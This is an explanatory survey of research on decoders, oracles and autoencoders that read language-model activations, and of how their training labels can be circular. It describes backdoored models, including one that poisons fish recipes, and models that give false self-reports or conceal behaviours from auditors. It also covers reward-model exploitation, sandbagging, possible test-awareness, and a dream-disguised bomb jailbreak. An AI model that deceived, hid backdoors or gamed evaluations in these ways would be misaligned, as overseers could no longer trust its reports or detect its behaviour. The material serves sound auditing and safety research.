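2. For each value, they generated system prompts that state or imply it, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children". For each attribute, they generated user messages that call for knowledge of it, such as a question about what to wear to a wedding.
3. The subject model replied twice to each combination of system prompt and user message.
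4. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the user's message and the reply, but not the system prompt, and chose which value the assistant had assumed. It usually judged each reply ten times, with the options in different orders.
5. The researchers kept a combination only if the judge's choice matched the value they had planted in the system prompt.
6. OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 checked the surviving examples again and wrote four questions and answers about each.

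The test in the fifth step has two parts. Let p(a) be the probability that the judge gives to value a, averaged over the replies and orderings, and let p₀(a) be the same average when the system prompt is empty. If a\* is the planted value, a combination passes when a\* has the highest p(a) and

p(a\*) > p₀(a\*) + 0.01

The second condition removes cases where the model would have made the same assumption anyway. Suppose the planted country is the United States and p(a\*) is 0.95. If p₀(a\*) is also 0.95, because the model assumes by default that users are American, the reply doesn't show whether the model used the system prompt. About 20% of combinations (78,964 of 399,232) passed the filter for the 8B model, and about 26% passed for the 70B model.

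The decoder was then trained the same way as Pan and colleagues' decoder. It received activations only from the user's message, so it had no direct access to the system prompt that contained the answer.

In this procedure, the labels come from the system prompt, and the subject's behaviour is used only to filter them. If the system prompt implied a Japanese user and the model replied with advice for Americans, Choi and colleagues discarded the example rather than relabelling it "American". The training data therefore contain facts that the prompt implied and the subject's behaviour reflected, but no examples of a subject believing something different from its prompt. The labels do not depend on the subject's self-reports.

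### Results against direct questioning

The hardest test used PRISM, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, along with survey answers the participants gave about themselves. Clues about the user are much subtler in these conversations than in the training data. For the 8B model, the decoder named the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly.

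For this test, Choi and colleagues also measured the subject model's revealed beliefs about the user's gender by asking it to write an imaginary Wikipedia infobox and an imaginary obituary for the user. The decoder agreed with the revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than it agreed with the user's actual gender. It also predicted revealed beliefs better than a linear probe did, but the probe had been trained on users' actual genders, not on revealed beliefs.

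The gap was larger for the 70B model. Its decoder scored 0.47, while the model itself scored 0.26 when asked a free-form question and 0.06 when asked a multiple-choice one. But if nearly everyone in the data is a man or a woman, always guessing the more common gender would score about 0.5, so the decoder's score is weak evidence that it could read gender at all. The subject model's scores were well below 0.5, which suggests that it usually declined to name either gender and that most of the gap probably comes from those refusals.

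Choi and colleagues report that direct questioning was often effective with the 8B model, especially in multiple-choice form, and suggest that developers may not have trained this model thoroughly to refuse. Direct questioning did worse on gender than on less sensitive attributes. On short first-person descriptions that hint at a user's country, occupation or religion, free-form questions to the 8B model beat the decoder that had not been trained on the test attributes. If direct questions reveal what a subject model has assumed, a decoder may add little.

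Another comparison makes it less clear how much the behaviour labels contributed. Choi and colleagues trained a decoder for the same 8B subject on the original LatentQA data, whose answers do not depend on the subject's behaviour. On PRISM, it read user attributes about as well as the decoder trained on behaviour labels, so the advantage over direct questioning there does not seem to depend on those labels. It did slightly worse on held-out attributes in the format of the training data, and read the first-person descriptions almost perfectly. Removing the behaviour filter from the new data made reading worse, but the filter also removes badly written examples, which could explain the drop.

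### Steering tests

A decoder's answer could match the subject's behaviour without identifying anything the subject uses. Choi and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the activations changed the decoder's answers and the subject's behaviour together. For example, they adjusted the activations over 20 small steps until the decoder's answers favoured Lebanon instead of Switzerland as the user's country. They then put the altered activations back into the subject and observed its replies.

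The result depended on which layers the decoder read. When the decoder read every layer, the subject's behaviour usually shifted to the new value. When it read only layer 15, its answer changed but the subject's behaviour changed much less. In that case the adjustment altered the decoder's output without altering what the subject relied on, even though the two decoders were about equally accurate at reading. Accuracy at predicting behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a decoder has found the cause of that behaviour.

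In a second test, the researchers identified small groups of neurons that influenced the subject's beliefs, such as 14 neurons for France. They strengthened these neurons while the subject read a message from, say, someone who starts every day with kimchi stew. The subject became more likely to write "France" in the user's infobox, and this time the answers of both kinds of decoder moved towards France as well. The message stayed the same, so recovering its text cannot explain why the decoders' answers moved.

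### Predictive Concept Decoders

Researchers can also train an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, argues for training on tasks like this, which an assistant could do well only by learning something about the model's internal structure. Researchers can check the predictions against what the model does, so they can generate as much training data as their resources allow.

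Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put this into practice for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their system has an encoder, which turns each activation into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder, which sees only that list and the question. For an activation a, the encoder computes

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

Each row of W₁ represents one of 32,768 learned concepts, and W₁a + b gives each concept a score. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ turns the result into a vector for the decoder. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it selects have to be useful for many questions. When the decoder gives a surprising answer, a person can check which concepts were active.

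In the first stage of training, the subject reads 32 tokens of a web page, the encoder receives activations from the last 16, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens of the page. The labels at this stage are therefore ordinary text, normally written by a person. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match the subject's own predictions, which worked slightly worse. Labels taken from the subject's behaviour are used only in the second stage, when the decoder trains on the user-attribute data of Choi and colleagues. Using web text as labels weakens Steinhardt's argument as it applies to the first stage because, as Bauer and colleagues point out, predicting web text may require only knowing the text that came before.

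Huang and colleagues compared their system with direct questioning and with a LatentQA decoder trained on the same data. Whether the test could be passed by text inversion varied:

| Test | What the decoder must report | Is it in the text? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak disguised as a dream | The harmful action | Yes, in plain words | 50% for the new decoder, under 30% for every other method |
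| Jailbreak that splits the action into three words | The harmful action | Yes, in pieces | Removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's score |
| Secret hint | That the subject used a hint | Yes | Best without the concept limit; LatentQA close behind; direct questioning far behind |
| Injected concept | The concept | No, the user only says "Hi." | The new decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the subject |

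A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. In the dream version, a character falls asleep and sees a lesson called, for instance, "how to build a bomb" on a blackboard, and the model has to fill in the teacher's instructions. The decoder received activations from this prompt and counted as aware if it named the action, which it could have done by recovering the lesson's title. The direct questions asked what the subject had been "thinking about" and never whether the request was harmful, so a plainer question might have worked better.

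In the hint test, the user asked for a prime number, such as the 9,950th, and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used any shortcuts, the subject tended to invent a clever method. It was following the prompt, which had told it not to mention the hint and to pretend that it had worked out the answer itself. Anyone reading the conversation could also have seen the hint. The result shows that a decoder need not repeat a subject's false account, but this decoder's training labels contained no such accounts to imitate.

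The injected concepts are better evidence that the decoder reads activations. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "trumpets" to the activations over the greeting, so the decoder could get the concept only from those activations. The decoder had never trained on activations altered this way.

Huang and colleagues also describe an answer that is hard to check against behaviour. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually says that it is concerned for the user's safety. But when the decoder was asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts. But that description also mentions full stops and future events, so the concept may be active on a wide range of text. Running the same check on harmless requests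 would show whether the concept is related to refusing.

### Questions about the rest of a chain of thought

Bauer and colleagues take the labels for their chain-of-thought questions from what the subject model writes next. For example, if the model sets up a pair of equations in the first half of its reasoning and solves them by substitution in the second half, the question might be "Which method is the model about to use?" and the label "Substitution".

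To measure the effect of these questions alone, they kept the layers and the token-prediction data the same, trained each version on 50 million tokens and repeated the training with three random seeds. The new questions raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310 and made the oracle's answers more specific, which also gave the judge more chances to find invented details.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from taking labels from the subject, because the old and new questions also differ in who wrote them and in how hard they are to answer from nearby text. Having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new questions about other people's text, with the same instructions, would help separate these effects. The new data are also disproportionately mathematics, so the method may not produce the same gain on other text, such as conversations about personal advice.

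Whether written reasoning counts as behaviour or as another self-report depends on the question. "Substitution" is a behaviour label because the model did substitute. A label that explains why the model chose an answer is a self-report label if it takes the reason from the model's own explanation. In the hint test, one of Llama's explanations was that it had used precomputed tables of primes. "The model is about to claim that it used tables" would have been a true label for the activations, but "The model is using tables" would have been false. A decoder trained on labels like the false one would learn to repeat the subject model's false explanations.

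The outside model that writes the questions cannot reliably distinguish these cases because it is given only the text. Researchers could limit the problem by asking only about later steps, results and final answers, but they would lose most questions about motives, which are often the ones a safety auditor cares about.

A label of this kind also records only one possible continuation. If the model would use substitution 60% of the time and elimination 40%, the ideal decoder assigns those probabilities, even though each training example has just one method as its label. Sampling several continuations of the same text would give a better label but take more compute.

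### The ceiling on behaviour labels

Behaviour labels remove the dependence on what the subject says about itself, but the argument from the training loss still applies. Let x be a conversation, z a follow-up prompt such as the request for an infobox, y the subject's reply, and g(y) the judge's verdict on that reply. A decoder trained on these verdicts has the lowest loss when its probabilities match

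P(g(y) | h, q)

where h is the subject's activations on x and q is the question. But anyone who can run the subject can add z to the conversation, sample some replies and apply the same judge. With enough samples, this gives the probability of each verdict as precisely as they like. On the kinds of conversation it trained on, a perfect decoder could at best match this procedure.

In the PRISM result, the decoder agreed with the subject's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than direct questioning did. Indirect questioning, by repeating the infobox and obituary requests, would presumably have agreed far more often than the decoder, since Choi and colleagues used those requests to define the revealed belief.

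The judge can introduce its own errors. If it treats advice about dresses as proof that the model assumed the user was a woman, the decoder will learn the same stereotype. Some follow-up prompts are also close to self-reports. For the first-person descriptions, the researchers wrote the start of the infobox, up to "gender =", and let the subject complete it, which is much like asking for the user's gender with a prefilled reply.

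A prediction can still be useful when observing the subject's behaviour is possible but takes a lot of compute. Measuring one revealed belief on PRISM took ten replies to each of two prompts and six judgements of each reply. For 10,000 conversations, that is 200,000 replies and 1.2 million judgements. The decoder uses activations that the subject has already computed and can answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Its predictions may be accurate enough for choosing which conversations to investigate, even if their error rate would be too high for the investigation itself.

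A prediction can also be useful because it comes before the behaviour. If an agent is about to delete a customer's files, a warning helps only if it comes first, and researchers can't always test what the agent would do in a safe copy of the system. The decoder in the jailbreak test worked from the prompt alone, before the subject had replied. Researchers should compare a decoder used this way with a model that reads the same prompt, since that model could give an equally early warning. They have less reason to use a decoder on a short chain of thought, where they can wait for the next paragraph. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings, reading the chain of thought gives the same insight as their oracle.

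Sometimes no suitable follow-up prompt exists. When Choi and colleagues asked the Llama models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about. They found two prompts that worked for gender with the 8B model, but none for other attributes or for the 70B model. A decoder trained on cases with good prompts might still be useful in the remaining cases, if what it has learned transfers.

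Tests of behaviour prediction also need a baseline that uses no information about the subject model. Blandfort and Pawar predicted each model's behaviour from the average behaviour of other models and reached a correlation of 0.53, far better than any method that asked the model about itself. A decoder could get a good score by learning what AI assistants usually do. Researchers can check for this by testing the decoder on behaviours where the subject differs from other models.

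### States that never reach the labels

A subject model may represent something that does not affect any reply the researchers sample. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports a possible example in Llama 3.2-3B. Linear probes on the model's activations could distinguish four age groups of users, but the model was poor at acknowledging the user's age or acting on it.

The filter that Choi and colleagues used would discard most such cases, because the judge would find no assumption about age in the replies. If researchers kept them and wrote the label "The assistant has not assumed any age", training would teach the decoder to deny information that is present in the activations. The label is correct by the standard of Choi and colleagues, who are interested in beliefs that influence behaviour and doubt that a model's "true" representation of an attribute is well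 defined, but an auditor who wants to know what the model could use in a future conversation would call it false.

Information that never affects behaviour is probably harmless. The more serious cases are those in which it affects behaviour only in situations the researchers did not sample. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. One of their models usually gives safe recipes but adds a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. Another replies in French when the prompt contains a rare string of characters. They argue that no fixed set of tests can reliably find such behaviours, because there are too many possible triggers.

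Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and researchers collect labels from 100,000 random prompts. The chance that any of them contains the trigger is about 10%. If one does, the decoder gets only one relevant example. Kutsyk and Zieliński avoid having to search for triggered prompts by starting from the data used to fine-tune the model, which include the triggered examples. They train an adapter that makes the model describe what it learned from those data, and this method detected all seven of the hidden behaviours they tested. An auditor without the fine-tuning data could not use it.

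Behaviour labels could even teach a decoder to ignore a hidden state, as the oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* seem to have learned to ignore a secret word. In that study, linear probes identified the word a subject model had been trained on with almost perfect accuracy, even from its activations on unrelated prompts, though they may have been distinguishing the individual fine-tuned models rather than the words. Replies to unrelated prompts don't mention the secret word, so behaviour labels for them wouldn't either, and training would not reward the decoder for reporting it.

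A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Blandfort and Pawar say that their controls cannot detect this, and that it might explain the good behaviour of some leading models in their evaluations. A decoder trained on labels from test-like prompts would learn to predict that good behaviour, and sampling more replies to the same prompts would not correct the labels. Blandfort and Pawar also ran models on newly generated scenarios that resembled the real evaluations. The models' behaviour in these scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with their behaviour in the evaluations, so even without deliberate concealment, labels from one set of prompts can be a poor guide to behaviour on another.

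## Labels from known facts and measured interventions

Researchers can get labels for a decoder without having the subject model describe itself. They can plant a backdoor in the model, use text whose properties someone has already recorded, or change an activation and measure what happens to the output. Researchers who plant a backdoor know it is there, even if it responds to only one prompt in a million and sampling the model's behaviour could miss it.

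Labels from known facts and measured interventions can remove the circularity from training, evaluation or both. A decoder trained on the subject model's self-reports learns to imitate that model, and an evaluation that uses self-reports as the answer key won't reveal the imitation. So far, researchers have mostly used planted secrets as answer keys, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they tested their Activation Oracles.

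### Planted facts

If a system prompt contains the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the subject model has certainly processed those words, but it may not accept the claim. "The prompt gives 450°F" is therefore a safe label, but "The model believes that cakes bake at 450°F" is false if the subject ignores the prompt.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how far Llama 3.3 70B accepted 24 planted false claims, ranging from plausible news events to an inverse cube law of gravity. They planted the claims through persuasive system prompts, direct edits to the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true. The direct edits mostly failed. Prompted models used the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but often abandoned them after another model argued against them for four turns. Models fine-tuned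 on the documents usually kept defending the claims, except for the most absurd ones.

Some of these models have no single belief for a label to describe. The model fine-tuned on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. "The model believes the inverse cube law" would be a reasonable label for its activations while it solved the problems, but a poor one while it criticised the text.

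Researchers can check whether the subject has taken in a fact by observing how it uses that fact, but the labels then depend on behaviour again. Like the filter that Choi and colleagues used, this check will tend to discard facts that the subject represents but doesn't act on, which are among the facts an auditor would most like a decoder to find.

A probe could replace the behavioural check, but it may be too lenient. Slocum and colleagues found that a standard truth probe classified most planted claims as true, whether they came from a prompt or from fine-tuning, although the prompted models abandoned them much more easily. They also trained stricter probes on a smaller Llama model to separate planted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones planted by fine-tuning. The researchers caution that a probe might detect some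 quirk of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests activation oracles and other methods on models with planted quirks, and concludes that the results depend strongly on how the quirk was trained in. A decoder's good score on one set of planted secrets may therefore be weak evidence that it can find secrets a model acquired in another way.

Training a decoder on a model with a planted secret can make it worse at finding that secret if the labels never name it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, oracles trained this way succeeded in only 51% of cases, even when a judge also accepted close associates of the secret word. An oracle trained on the unmodified model succeeded in 99%.

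Labels that name the secret might prevent this if the secret varies. If every training example came from a subject whose word is "leaf", the decoder could reach zero loss by always answering "leaf". If the examples came equally from 20 subjects with different words, a decoder that ignored the activations could not get its average loss below ln 20, or about 3.0, so training would reward the decoder for reading the activations. Bauer and colleagues list training on activations from fine-tuned models as a direction for future work. Such a decoder would still have to generalise from secrets that researchers invented to ones they don't know.

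### Labels attached to text

Most of the labels for the Activation Oracles come from classification datasets and neighbouring tokens. For a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?", the dataset supplies the answer, regardless of what the subject would have said. This removes the circularity from training, but the labels describe the text, not the subject's state. If the subject misreads a sarcastic film review as praise, the dataset label is still "negative", so the loss rewards a decoder for classifying the review correctly and penalises it for reporting the subject's mistake. A decoder that recovers the review from the activations and judges it independently would do very well.

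Even so, these labels seem to help decoders find facts that are not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained model with three training mixtures: the LatentQA questions alone, those questions plus classification, and the full mixture with token prediction. They tested each on 12 pairs of model and evaluation task, including the secret-keeping tests and the questions about invented people. The full mixture scored highest on 10 of the 12 pairs and was within the margin of error of the best result on the other two.

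Each step also added more examples, so the researchers ran a second comparison on Qwen3-8B with 400,000 examples in each mixture. One mixture contained only LatentQA questions and classification. In the other, 60% of the examples were token prediction. The mixture with token prediction did better on most measures, despite having less than half as many examples of question answering. The full million examples did better still, so both variety and quantity seem to matter.

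The benefit varies between models. On the questions about invented people, every training mixture gave Claude Haiku 3.5 about the same score. On the secret-keeping tests, a decoder trained only on the LatentQA questions matched the best earlier white-box methods to within a standard error. None of the mixtures contained self-report labels, so these experiments can't show how much worse circular labels would have been.

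Newer recipes still rely on text. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gives the data mix for Choi and colleagues' 2026 oracle: 37.5% questions about users, 37.5% prediction of web text that the subject didn't write, 20% prediction of the subject's responses and 5% prediction of its next reasoning step. Training takes 4,500 steps of 64 examples each, or 288,000 examples, about 108,000 of them web text.

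Bauer and colleagues warn that a decoder may lower its token-prediction loss by learning surface statistics that don't make it more useful. They also trained oracles on narrow tasks with known answers. The oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. So a probe may be enough when researchers have labels for their exact question. A decoder is more useful for questions without labels, but its training on text has to generalise to them.

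### Measured effects of interventions

A measured intervention produces a label about the subject's computation that neither the subject nor an outside model has to judge. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used a method called activation patching. In their illustration, the subject completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers then take activations from the same sentence about Rome and put them in place of those at one token, across a block of layers. If the answer becomes "Italy", the training label says that the output would change to "Italy". In symbols,

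label = d(M(x), M(x; h ← h′))

Here M(x) is the subject's output on the text x, h is the original activation, h′ is its replacement, and d records whether the output changed and what it became. An explainer model learns to predict these labels from the text, the replacement activation and a description of where it goes. The test items also have measured outcomes, so the method avoids the circularity in both training and evaluation.

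Their second task was to predict what happens when researchers remove a hint, such as "Hint: The answer is B", from a multiple-choice question. They worded the hint differently for each subject so that removing it changed the answer in roughly half of the examples. Before any training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Its predictions were correct for 96.4% of the questions where the answer stayed the same, but for only 10.3% of those where it changed. A decoder trained on these predictions would learn that hints almost never matter, whereas the measured labels record how often they do. The conflict items in this task are particularly useful because nobody had trained Qwen to conceal anything.

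The table gives the percentage of cases in which the explainer's whole prediction was correct.

| Subject | Intervention | Subject explains itself after training | Another model explains it after training | Subject without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Activation patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation patching | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
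| Llama-3.1-8B | Removing a hint | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Qwen and Llama each serve as the subject, with the other as the comparison model. In all four comparisons, the subject learned to explain itself better than the other model learned to explain it. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that another model can't.

Little of the advantage seems to come from the activations the explainer receives. Without the replacement activation, Qwen's score on activation patching fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still higher than Llama's score with it. In the hint task, the explainer received only text. A copy of the subject can process the same text with nearly the same weights and work out how the subject would respond. This simulation is a good way to answer questions about what the subject would output, but it is a problem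 with self-report labels, because the copy can then simulate the subject's denials.

Later work casts some doubt on privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* tested the same pair of models on a broader task, predicting how changes to a prompt would affect the subject's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. The paper suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that a broad task needs more training data because the predictor must first learn the subject's general habits. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a linear probe on embeddings of the input did as well as the models themselves on the introspection tests it studied. A model may therefore be able to predict its own behaviour without inspecting its internal state.

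#### Feature descriptions

Li, Guo and colleagues also trained explainers to describe features, which are directions in the subject's activations that respond to particular kinds of input. For example, a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" could be described as "city names". Another language model wrote these descriptions after seeing examples of text where each feature was active. The training labels are therefore that model's interpretation of measured activations, rather than the subject's own answers.

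Many of the labels were poor. The researchers examined 100 cases in which an automated judge had given the explainer zero for failing to match the label. They attributed 43.5% to bad labels and about 27% to unexplained errors by the explainer. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", but its label mentioned computational and algorithmic processes. The explainer correctly described the feature as marking comparisons or contrasts.

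The explainer may even have improved slightly on its labels overall. A separate model, the simulator, used each description to predict where the feature would be active, and the researchers measured how well the predictions correlated with the feature's real activity. The explainer's descriptions scored 45.1 out of 100 and the original labels 43.3. The simulator had trained on labels from the same source, so the comparison is not fully independent. A small improvement is plausible if the errors in the original labels were scattered enough to average out. A subject's consistent denial of one fact would not average out in this way. The researchers could detect the improvement only because they had measured the features' activity and could compare the descriptions with it.

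Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Qwen did, scoring 76.2 to Qwen's 70.3 with the automated judge. The gap in simulator scores was wider on complete activations, which the explainers had not trained on, at 49.7 to 21.1. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with very similar activations, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B on both tests. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 12.6 on complete activations, which rose to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the subject's activations into the 70B model's format. Much of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore be compatibility between the two models' activations.

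A matching explainer also needs far less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final judge score, while Qwen reached 35%. This matters for measured labels because each one requires additional runs of the subject model. Even with many such labels, an explainer that can predict the effect of a swap may not have learned to answer "What is the model's goal?". An auditor would need that ability to transfer to questions that no single intervention can settle.

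### Known weight changes

Researchers can also fix the label first and then build a model to match it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, did this in four steps:

1. They chose a topic, such as Harry Potter, as the answer to "What topic were you trained on?"
2. They generated example conversations in which an assistant keeps referring to that topic, but only after a code at the start of the user's message.
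3. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those conversations.
4. They repeated this for 4,760 topics and used 4,660 of the resulting models to train one adapter that makes a model name its topic when asked.

Goel and colleagues choose the topic before the model exists, which breaks the circle in both training and evaluation. Text inversion can't help the adapter, because every model receives the same question. The researchers attach the adapter to the fine-tuned model, which then answers about itself, so the adapter is not strictly a decoder. They leave open whether it works mainly by interpreting weights or activations.

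On the 100 topics held out from training, the adapter for Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 out of 5. The fine-tuned models scored 1.21 when asked directly, close to the minimum of 1. The adapter did about as well as an outside model that read the answers to 20 questions asked with the secret code. It still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

The adapter did not transfer to another kind of fine-tuning. The researchers trained a second adapter on models that had learned about invented news events, where the correct answer was a headline. They then tried each adapter on the other's models:

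| Method (Qwen3-4B) | Models with a hidden topic | Models with a news event |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was almost useless outside its own kind of task. Another version, trained to report the three-digit code that triggers the behaviour, found none of the 100 held-out codes in any of the five models tested. Correct labels are therefore not enough to make an adapter generalise, or even to make it learn every fact that researchers can label.

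#### Training on more kinds of behaviour

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 682 models in eight categories, including models with backdoors, harmful roles and deliberately poor performance. The paper tested it on AuditBench, whose 56 models had learned hidden behaviours in other ways and had also learned not to admit them. An auditing agent with an adapter trained on six of the categories identified the behaviour in 59% of cases. The next best tool reached 53%, and the best white-box tool 44%.

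More variety helped, but mainly with behaviours like those in training. With Qwen3-14B, increasing the number of categories from one to seven raised the rate at which models named new behaviours of familiar kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. In another test, the subject had learned dozens of ways to exploit a reward model, which scores answers during training. It reported 16 of 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it, but never reported the aim that connected them.

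Training on correct labels can still produce systematic errors. The adapter tended to report behaviours seen in training even when a model had none of them. Adding models with benign roles to the training set also lowered its average success on one group of misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful.

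They also tested whether it matters if a fine-tuned model displays its planted behaviour. For most categories, an outside model had filtered the fine-tuning data to keep only responses that showed the behaviour, but some of the fine-tuned models never displayed it in tests. Leaving these models out of the adapter's training made no clear difference. Fine-tuning may have left a readable trace even in these models, or there may have been too few of them to affect the result.

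An auditor faces a harder case when a behaviour was already in the original model rather than planted later. Shenoy and colleagues imitated this by training the adapter on further fine-tuned copies of two AuditBench models, with labels that named only the newly planted behaviours. The adapter reported the old behaviours in 8% and 10% of its answers, compared with 22% and 26% when they were added to the model after the adapter's training. Like the oracles that learned to ignore a secret word, the adapter was worse at reporting something that was present throughout its training but absent from its labels.

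## Training without labels by reconstructing activations

Any set of written labels can have gaps, like the one that made Shenoy and colleagues' adapter worse at reporting old behaviours. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in May 2026, are an attempt to train a decoder without labels. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the larger the first model's reward.

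This reward does not depend on what the subject says about itself. If a subject is hiding a word and its activation contains some information about that word, a description that names the word should make the activation easier to reconstruct, whatever the subject would say if asked.

### The two models and the loss

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the first model the verbalizer and the second the reconstructor. Both have the subject's architecture. Each round of training has four steps:

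1. The subject reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. They rescale h to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z, which consists of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the subject's layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs an estimate of h, written AR(z).
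4. The reconstructor's weights change to reduce the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because the error can't be traced back through a choice of words. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

The loss is the squared error, averaged over activations and descriptions:

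L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The researchers report results as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

Reconstruction training can use any activation because it needs no labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that supervised decoders can train only on cases where researchers already know what the activations contain, such as a persona set by a system prompt. These cases are narrow, so the decoder has to generalise far beyond them to handle the ones auditors care about.

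An auditor using the autoencoder also doesn't need to think of the right question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. An auditor would have been unlikely to ask a decoder whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, and the question itself would have suggested an answer that the decoder could guess.

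### Where outside labels come back in

Training did not work when both models started as copies of the subject. The verbalizer wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore added a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there as it predicted the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. This gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.6–0.8. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting far from its initial style.

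Claude Opus 4.5 was given only the text, so its descriptions are an outside model's guesses about the subject, much like o1-preview's answers in the LatentQA data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Only the second stage of training works without labels.

In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned verbalizers on the LatentQA data so that users could ask questions. These decoders beat a version of Opus 4.6 that had gone straight to the question-answering stage, but more reconstruction training did not always help. Training a model to reproduce the preceding text was simpler and often worked about as well. Rewording a question also shifted scores by as much as 10%.

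Bauer and colleagues suggest replacing LatentQA at this stage with questions about topics that recur across many descriptions of the same activation. This would remove invented details that appear in only a few descriptions, but would turn any mistake the verbalizer makes consistently into a training label.

*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) presents a very similar method, developed independently. Its decoder for Qwen3-8B was first trained on about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and token prediction. The decoder then wrote four descriptions of each activation and was rewarded for how closely a second model's reconstruction matched the original. Both methods therefore begin with labels that an outside model wrote.

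### Why a good reconstruction can come from false statements

For a given description, the best reconstruction is roughly the average of all the activations that the verbalizer describes that way. The loss therefore measures how well the descriptions group similar activations, regardless of what the words mean. If a verbalizer swapped "dog" and "cat" in every description, a reconstructor trained on those descriptions could learn the swap and reach the same loss. In practice, words tend to keep their usual meanings because both models were already trained on English, and because of the warm start and the penalty.

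In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner tested how much the warm start matters. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one with normal descriptions and one with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the trained verbalizers' claims with the text.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
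|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims were false. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. In a side experiment, an autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which deals with the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

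Training for reconstruction does remove useless text. When Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start description with Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, and then the reward does not train the verbalizer to drop it.

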